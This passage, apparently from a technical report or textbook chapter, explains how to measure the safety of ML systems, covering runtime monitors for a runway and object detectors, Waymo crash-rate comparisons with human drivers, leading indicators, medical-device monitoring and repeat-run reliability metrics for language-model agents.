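B is better on all three measures, although it would be a poor fog detector. For both monitors, safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.10, the detector's error rate. As a baseline, rejecting 200 images at random would catch about 20 errors, so A does contain some information about where the detector fails.

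### Three monitors for a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately (an IoU below 0.7) or reported a runway that was not there. The network alone had a residual hazard of 0.202, meaning it made an error on about one image in five.

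They combined three kinds of monitor:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the limits for a normal approach, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. It does not use the image.
- The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual complexity) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
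- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor examines the network's internal values for each runway it reports. It rejects the result if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

The last column of the table gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random. This gain equals the share of images rejected times the detector's error rate.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
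|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the monitors rejected about half the errors, but they also discarded 39% of the images that the detector got right, a high availability cost of about 0.3. The error rate among the images they accepted fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

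Each monitor caught about the same number of errors, but the OMS monitor rejected fewer than half as many correct results as either of the others. It was also the only one that clearly did better than random rejection. Dario and colleagues cite the nearly additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other. This evidence is weak, because three monitors that rejected images at random would also have nearly additive gains.

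The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, because its purpose is to stop the system from operating outside its intended conditions, even when the detector is right. An operator who never meant to use the system outside those conditions loses nothing when the monitor rejects images taken there.

In a second test, Dario and colleagues altered the images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor could not detect any of the corruptions, because they did not change the recorded positions and angles. The table shows some results for the other two monitors.

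| Corruption | Hazard without a monitor | OOD safety gain | OOD availability cost | OMS safety gain | OMS availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Severe noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The OOD monitor now had the larger safety gain for most corruptions, although the two were about equal for medium frosted blur. It removed all the hazard from defocus blur and severe noise by rejecting every image. Rejecting images is sensible when the detector fails on 82% of them, but less so in medium fog, where the detector is right about three-quarters of the time. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of correct detections acceptable because such corruptions are rare, but whether it is acceptable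 depends on where the aircraft flies.

Under severe noise, the OMS monitor did worse than random rejection. The network was wrong on only 36% of the images the monitor rejected, compared with 82% of all the images. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the runways the network reports, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds none. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out obviously abnormal images first and using the OMS monitor on the rest.

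They conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems. Their measures also treat each image separately. An aircraft receives many images during an approach and could do without 40% of them if the rejections were scattered, but not if the rejections all came in the last few seconds.

Better monitors of a network's internal values may help. EASA's guidance lists the input, the output and the "situation representation", which is the model's internal description of the scene, as things to monitor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check on the situation representation that discards a prediction if the meaningful internal features the model normally relies on are absent.

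### A monitor with readable rules for driving

A monitor that is a neural network can be as hard to understand as the model it checks. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025) instead trained a monitor based on fuzzy rules, which describe conditions by how closely they resemble typical examples. The monitor uses the weather, road type, time of day and image quality to predict whether an object detector will miss something.

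The monitor learned ten groups of conditions from images in the BDD100K driving dataset and classed two as unreliable. One was a clear night on a city street with very low brightness and contrast. Engineers can read these conditions and exclude them from the car's operational design domain (ODD), which is a practical advantage regardless of the monitor's scores.

Salvi and colleagues then tested it within the reduced ODD, first on all missed objects and then only on misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car ahead. These are their results for the dangerous misses:

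| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor reduced availability by far the least, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. On this test, the car would have been just as safe without it and available slightly more often. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it improves safety. They attribute the low gain to the ODD, which already excludes the worst conditions, leaving little hazard to remove. That may be true, but the other monitors did remove some of that hazard, although they reduced availability more than drivers would accept.

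Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same number in every row, but the sums range from 0.0038 to 0.0057 for dangerous misses and from 0.396 to 0.475 for all missed objects. The rows may come from different sets of images, in which case the monitors are not strictly comparable. Only about a dozen images contain dangerous misses, far too few to rank five monitors.

### Who sets the returns

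The same monitor can look excellent or nearly useless depending on how evaluators define the returns used to score it. Guerin and colleagues showed this with a simulated car that must brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. Their monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or an object appears too suddenly to be plausible. They ran the scenario 53 times with various image faults and scored the monitor in two ways.

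| What the returns measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first method, the monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard with little downside. By the second, it prevented only half the collisions and cut driving time by 80%. In this simulation, the car stayed stopped after braking, so a single false alarm early in a run eliminated all the remaining driving time. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose less driving time with the same monitor.

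Guerin and colleagues expect the safety return to come from the system's safety analysis and the mission return from its design. This is the right division of work, but engineers still have to decide how much worse one error is than another. The three measures also do not determine how much availability is worth giving up for a given gain in safety. To choose between two monitors that differ in both safety and availability, engineers need something like the expected cost used in medicine, or a fixed limit on residual hazard.

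### Whether the fallback is safe

Counting every rejected error as a gain assumes that the fallback is safe. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. If the monitor rejects every landing zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on rejecting dangerous zones, but only about a third when scored on where the drone would land. Rejecting a good zone can force the drone to land somewhere worse, so the safety gain for a single image can be negative.

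Emergency braking has a similar problem, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, also warn against estimating the accident rate by multiplying the rate at which the driving software creates hazards by the share that the monitor fails to stop. This estimate becomes invalid when the software changes, because the new version may create different kinds of hazard.

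Suppose the old software creates 100 hazards per million kilometres and the monitor stops 90 of them, leaving ten crashes. A new version creates only 40 hazards, but they are harder to detect and the monitor stops only 20 of them. The car now has 20 crashes, although assuming that the monitor still stops 90% of hazards would predict four. In simulation, Terrosi and colleagues found that further training could make the software safer on its own but the whole vehicle less safe. This weakens the argument that a separate safety subsystem lets a company reuse evidence from one software version for the next.

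A fallback can also do more harm than the failures it prevents. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for simulated robot arms that stop and restart a task when they predict failure. In 1,000 attempts by one robot, about 137 would fail. One monitor would catch about 121 of these, saving about as much time in total as 11 restarts take. But each false alarm wastes the time of about 1.24 restarts, because the robot has to begin again. The monitor would therefore save time overall only if it raised false alarms on no more than about nine of the 863 successful attempts, or 1%, but its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%.

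In 15 comparisons involving several monitors, five conventional scores for detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, but no monitor was shown to waste less time than never intervening. Having the robot retreat and try again instead of restarting reduced the extra time by a factor of at least three. The failures in this study only wasted time, and many more false alarms would be justified for a robot that could injure someone.

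Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found the same problem in language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A second model predicted failures with an AUC of 0.94 and either undid the agent's last step or warned it. For one agent answering questions, this lowered the success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best. They give a simple condition for when intervening helps:

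p > d / (r + d),

where p is the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it ruins. In a trial on simulated household tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so intervening would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention raised its success rate by up to 2.8 percentage points in the full test. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) likewise recommends judging alarms for coding agents by whether the resulting action, such as a retry, fixes the failure.

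### From a test set to a rate per hour

A residual hazard of 0.105 means that the model is wrong and the monitors accept its output on 10.5% of test images. To convert this into accidents per hour, engineers also need the operational profile, the number of dangerous situations per hour, and the share of accepted errors that lead to harm.

Salvi and colleagues attempted part of this calculation for their object detector without the monitor. They used a miss rate of 23% per frame and assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. At 40 kilometres an hour and ten frames a second, this gives one encounter per 450 frames. They also assumed that every miss in an encounter causes a crash. The result was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour, which is far too high for any real car.

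The paper's description of the system suggests a much lower rate. The car's software keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses cause a crash. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. At 80 encounters an hour, the car would crash about once in ten million hours.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 million, although both use the same detector and miss rate. As with Pai's airport signs, engineers can find the true rate only by testing complete sequences of frames. These tests would also show whether the monitor rejects enough frames in time for the car to brake.

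## Measuring harm and near misses in service

Once a system is in service, its operators can count the harm it is involved in and divide by how much it is used. Some of the best data comes from driverless taxis, because Waymo, the largest US operator, publishes both its mileage and its crashes.

An outcome rate is the number of events of a given severity per unit of exposure, such as injury crashes per million miles. Researchers compare it with human driving by calculating a rate ratio:

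rate ratio = (fleet's crashes / fleet's miles) / (human drivers' crashes / human drivers' miles).

A ratio of 0.2 means that the fleet had 80% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

### Crash rates of driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from average human drivers in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals don't include any uncertainty in the human rate.

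| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

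Waymo employees have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. In 2024, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That rate is based on about three crashes, so the true rate could have been three times as high. The same group's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash.

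Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, including many that a human driver would never report. For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, read the descriptions of 736 such crashes from all companies up to the end of 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police.

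Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven 50 million miles. The rate ratio was 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes it was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), based on 14 crashes. Another seven crashes had injuries of unknown severity or no clear injury record. Counting all seven, and the equivalent crashes involving human drivers, as injury crashes would raise the ratio to about 0.25.

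Two groups with different methods and interests agree that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Their findings are not fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's mileage data and on crash reports that Waymo wrote.

Nobody can calculate comparable rates for most other operators. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a now-closed General Motors subsidiary, but they did not have Cruise's mileage. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) notes that Tesla blacks out the descriptions in its federal crash reports. In February 2026, the Chinese operator Apollo Go announced that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but China's government does not publish crash data.

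### What can be claimed about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reported that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing miles by deaths gives Waymo a worse record than American drivers, who average about 80 million miles per death.

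That comparison mixes two units. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death against the miles of both cars, while a company's figure counts it against the miles of its own car alone. The human data in *Rise of the machines* avoid this by counting every vehicle in a fatal crash. On city roads other than freeways, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles.

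At that rate, human drivers would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, so Waymo's two give a ratio of about 0.7. The 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.6, so Waymo's cars might be in about a tenth as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, or more than twice as many.

The fleet has now driven almost as far as the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but RAND assumed no deaths. With two fatal crashes and the human rate above, Waymo would need about 286 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, and each further fatal crash would add roughly 65 million. Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, expects a clear comparison to take around two billion miles. More deaths will enter the count, including some that the cars did little to cause. In August 2026, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*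 (2026) reported such a case in Dallas.

Commentators who seem to disagree are often discussing different outcomes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* bases its claim on serious injuries, which Waymo's cars are involved in about a tenth as often as human drivers. Zipper gives more weight to deaths. The evidence on serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but does not measure it directly.

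### Choices that move the result

Waymo's injury crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate Waymo uses for comparison ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's cars in San Francisco therefore have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in that city, but only 66% fewer than human drivers in Phoenix.

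Researchers can disagree about the human crash rate even within one city. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's figure. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the two sources' figures are almost identical for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's figure for San Francisco is still 3.6 times as high. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is better suited to judging its cars on the streets they use. Even using the lower human rate, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

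Both comparisons leave out freeways, so neither supports a claim about freeway driving. They also do not adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. This probably makes Waymo look worse than it would with an adjustment, since driving late at night is generally riskier. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

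The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for judging whether robotaxis reduce crashes compared with today's traffic, but not whether they drive as well as a careful person. A city that expects robotaxis to replace taxis may care more about how they compare with taxi drivers. Andrew Miller (2026), in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes a report from Impact NYC that Waymo's cars have more crashes with serious injuries or deaths per mile than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller rejects the finding. It is hard to reconcile with Waymo's record of three such crashes in 271 million miles, unless the report defined serious injuries differently, and it also compares driving in different cities.

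NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported count by 0.68, which raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's rate ratio would be 0.26 instead of 0.18. The correction is reasonable, but it comes from national data, and the unreported share may vary between cities. Waymo does not apply a correction to the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

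**Empty cars.** A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside who could be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 involved empty cars, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car had occupants. Empty trips therefore lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving. They cannot explain most of the 82% drop in injury crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same percentage.

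Understanding AI examined fault in 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, a vehicle or bicycle hit it from another direction. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and responsibility for the remaining four was mixed or unclear.

Human crash totals include crashes that other drivers caused, so comparing them with only the crashes Waymo caused would be unfair. Two-vehicle rear-end crashes allow a fair comparison, because each has one vehicle in front and one behind. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers, although with 13 such crashes the confidence interval just includes no difference. Insurance claims also take responsibility into account.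 Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles.

**Remote assistance.** When a Waymo car's software has low confidence in what to do, it can send a request for information to a person at a remote centre. The crash rate therefore measures the cars and these staff together. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a company cannot claim its car is safe without describing this human help. If a company doubled its fleet but not its remote staff, the old crash rate might no longer apply, and the mileage figures would not show that there were fewer staff per car.

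Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, but that would leave too few miles to judge each version. In data from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's rate of crashes worth reporting fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Chance could account for the drop, because the rates are based on just 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second.

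None of these choices comes close to eliminating Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, but several could reverse the conclusion for a fleet with a rate ratio of 0.8.

### What crash rates leave out

Crash rates arrive only after deployment, so they cannot help a company decide whether its next software version is safe enough to release.

Measures of harm also seldom isolate the ML component. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined 45 serious crashes from 2025. The one most clearly attributable to Waymo happened when a front wheel came off. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane. An SUV that tried to drive around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The object detector may have worked correctly in both cases.

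To find out how much a detector contributes to crashes, engineers could replay each crash in simulation, replacing the recorded detections with correct ones. If the simulated car still crashes, something else caused the crash. The same method could reveal detection errors in crashes that look like somebody else's fault.

These rates also omit dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In June 2026, Daniel Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* reported that Waymo's cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. The company had issued another recall in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the agency began examining whether that recall's software fix had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after it. Waymo's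 recall filing reported no collisions, so passing the buses did not change its crash rate.

### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a measure that can give warning before anyone is hurt. The UL 4600 standard connects such measures to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety performance indicator (SPI) combines a measurement with a threshold and tests one claim in that argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if there has been no crash.

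A common example is time to collision, which is the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction:

time to collision = distance between them / speed at which they are closing.

A car 15 metres behind a stopped truck and moving at 10 metres a second has 1.5 seconds left before it hits the truck. The table gives examples of indicators, with illustrative thresholds, and the claims they could test.

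| Indicator | Claim in the safety case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision below 1.5 seconds, per 1,000 miles | The car leaves enough room to avoid what is ahead | A car following one metre behind another at the same speed |
| Braking harder than 4 m/s², per 1,000 miles | The car recognises hazards early enough to slow down gently | A pedestrian for whom the car never brakes |
| Takeovers by a test driver, per 1,000 miles | The car can complete its route without help | Errors that the driver does not notice |
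| Passing a stopped school bus, per encounter | The car obeys the bus's signals | Passes that nobody records |

The school-bus indicator shows what a full definition includes. The claim is that the car stops for a bus whose red lights are flashing and whose stop arm is out, and waits until the signals are off. An encounter is any approach to such a bus on a road where the law requires the car to stop. A failure is an encounter in which the car passes the bus while the signals are on.

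The threshold can come from a safety objective, as in Pai's method for runway signs. Suppose a company accepts hitting a child at most once in ten million encounters, and estimates that a child is in the car's path in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. The limit is then one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters. By the 3/p rule, about 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the system meets this limit.

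Evidence against the claim can accumulate much faster. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the probability of two or more illegal passes in the first 1,000 encounters would be below 0.5%. If that many occurred, the company could stop operating near schools at the start and end of the school day while it looked for the cause. It would not have to wait for a collision, which could take millions of encounters.

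A car that fails to recognise a bus records neither an encounter nor a failure, so the company also needs data from another source, such as cameras on the buses. Calculating an incident rate also requires the number of encounters. The incidents since Waymo's software fix show that the fix did not solve the problem. Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but that does not establish that the rate stayed the same, because the fleet has probably driven more miles since the fix than before it.

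### Whether near misses predict crashes

Near misses are a useful substitute for crashes only if the two are related. The best-known evidence comes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which Virginia Tech researchers put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars for about a year. They recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes, or about 11 near crashes for every crash. In a 2010 analysis of these data, Guo, Klauer and colleagues found a strong relationship between the frequencies of crashes and near crashes, and no evidence that their causes differed. But estimates based on near crashes understated how much particular behaviours increased the risk of a crash.

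If there were always 11 near crashes for every crash, counting near crashes would give an estimate about three times as precise as counting crashes over the same distance. But most of the crashes in the study were minor, so the study provides little evidence about deaths.

The ratio between near misses and crashes may be very different for a driverless car than for human drivers. A car with fast reactions may let gaps get small and then brake in time, which produces many near misses and few crashes. A car that fails to detect some pedestrians may have few recorded near misses until it hits someone. A software update can also change the ratio, so a company has to check it again for each system instead of using the ratio for human drivers.

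Waymo's crashes suggest another problem with indicators based on the road ahead. These indicators measure the risk that a car will hit something in front of it, but Waymo's cars rarely do, and other vehicles usually run into them. Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they had nearly always stopped in the wrong place or for too long. A sudden stop increases the time to collision with the object in front but reduces it for the driver behind. A company should therefore measure time to collision both in front and behind, and count how often its cars stop where other drivers do not expect it.

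Near misses can still be useful without a fixed ratio of near misses to injuries. A sudden rise in them after an update is a reason to investigate.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. California has published companies' yearly counts, and journalists have often used them to rank the companies.

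Disengagement rates depend heavily on who is counting and where the cars drive. Baidu reported one disengagement per 206 miles in California in 2018 and one per 18,050 miles in 2019. Its cars are unlikely to have become almost 90 times safer in a year. A company can improve its figure by testing on easy roads, by excluding takeovers that it considers unnecessary, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes testing more dangerous.

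Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the takeover, as they do for a runtime monitor's interventions. Some companies do this and count only the takeovers that prevented a collision. This figure is more useful, but it depends on the simulator.

Engineers can learn a lot from individual disengagements. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, told Zipper that about 95% of disengagements and accidents involving autonomous vehicles happen in situations that are routine for people. A total count does not show this, and it is no longer available once cars operate without a driver on board. The nearest equivalent is then the frequency of requests to remote staff for help.

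### Medical devices after release

Medical data has the opposite gap, since hospitals know how many patients they treat but often don't know which of a device's answers were wrong.

US rules have long required manufacturers of medical devices to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their products. These reports do not include how many patients the device was used on, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them alone. They are also likely to omit many errors by AI-enabled devices. If the software and the doctor both miss a tumour, nobody may ever connect the delayed diagnosis with the software.

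In January 2025, the FDA issued nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommended that companies plan how they will monitor a device's performance after release, detect changes and respond to them. In September, the agency asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of such devices in practice, including which metrics to use, what should trigger a closer look and how to detect drift. The request imposed no new requirements.

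Unlike Waymo's pooled mileage, the FDA's predetermined change control plans specify in advance what evidence a software update needs. In a plan, a company describes how it may change a model, how it will test each change and what performance the new version must reach. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

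Monitoring detects changes slowly when errors are rare and the correct answer arrives late. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cancers when a hospital starts using it, and a new scanner raises this to 20%. If the hospital sees 50 cancers a year, it would then expect ten misses a year instead of five. At the old rate, ten or more misses would occur in only about 2% of years, so a year's data could reveal the change, but only if doctors eventually found all the missed cancers.

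Hospitals can track faster indicators, such as the share of scans that the tool flags or how often doctors overrule it. If the share of flagged scans drops the week the new scanner arrives, the hospital has reason to check a sample by hand immediately, though the cause could also be healthier patients. Overrules have the same weakness as disengagements, because a doctor who trusts the tool too much will rarely overrule it. The hospital can only determine whether the tool has become worse by checking cases, which also lets it recalculate the tool's net benefit.

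## Reliability of language-model agents over repeated tasks

Language-model agents can use tools such as a web browser or a company's database. A business may want one to handle the same kind of request thousands of times, often with nobody checking each result. Most benchmarks report the share of tasks an agent completes, usually from a single run. The business can't tell from this average whether an agent that booked a flight correctly today will do so again tomorrow.

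### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If p(t) is the agent's success rate on task t and the attempts are independent, the averages over T tasks are

pass@k = (1/T) × Σ [1 − (1 − p(t))ᵏ]

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ p(t)ᵏ.

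A programmer who can run reliable tests on eight versions of a program and keep one that works should look at pass@8. If every attempt takes effect, as when an agent issues refunds, pass^8 is the relevant figure. Two agents with the same average can differ widely on both:

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time at every task | 90% | Over 99.9% | 43% |
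| Always succeeds at nine tasks in ten, never at the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agent's pass^8, the probability that it succeeds in all eight attempts at a task, depends on how its failures are spread over the tasks. With an average success rate of 90%, pass^8 is lowest, at 43%, if the agent fails 10% of attempts at every task. It is highest, at 90%, if the agent always fails one task in ten and always completes the others. A business using the second agent can find the task that always fails and give it to a person, whereas with the first it would have to check everything.

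However, pass^k applies only to repetitions of one task. If eight customers make requests drawn at random from a large pool, either agent has a 43% chance of getting all eight right, because each request has a 10% chance of failing.

Estimating pass^k takes at least k runs of each task. If c of n runs succeed, C(c, k) / C(n, k) is an unbiased estimate. For four successes in five runs, this gives an estimated pass^2 of 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average. Five successes in five runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 55%.

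### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed 12 metrics meant to be independent of how many tasks an agent can do. The metrics fall into four categories, which the Princeton University team took from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Category | What the metrics compare or count |
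|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and costs over repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, format changes or rewording, divided by ordinary accuracy and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence against its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. The first agent in the previous table scores 0.64 and the second scores 1.

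The safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation),

with a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with the other categories could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average, and it has the same problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that builds on this work, describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. It adds two further properties for systems that act on the world or keep a memory: whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can govern them.

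Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service worker who changes bookings and issues refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether they had broken any rules.

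Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model. The agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Most handled tool failures and format changes well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded.

Newer models did improve in other ways. Their confidence matched their success rates more closely, although on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing the tasks they failed from those they completed. They also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

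Consistency has improved slowly partly because of how it is calculated. Suppose an old model always fails at a task and a new one succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency for that task drops from 1 to 0, even though the new model succeeds more often. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more, but a small model can also be consistent by failing every time. For a buyer who wants dependable successes, pass^k is a better measure because it only rises when an agent succeeds more often.

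Predictability is also not fully separate from accuracy. It enters the overall score through the Brier score, defined here as one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75. One that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91, even though neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

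Reliability is worth measuring separately even for very capable agents, because accuracy doesn't limit the harm an agent does when it fails. The objection that such agents will be reliable anyway is correct for outcomes, since an agent that succeeds in 99% of runs must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96.

The study is small for claims about safety. It used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Running each task five times gives 130 runs. Even if all 130 were independent and free of violations, the 3/p rule would only support the claim that the violation rate is below about 2.3%. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies require minimum scores before letting an agent work unsupervised, but do not propose values.

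### METR's time horizon

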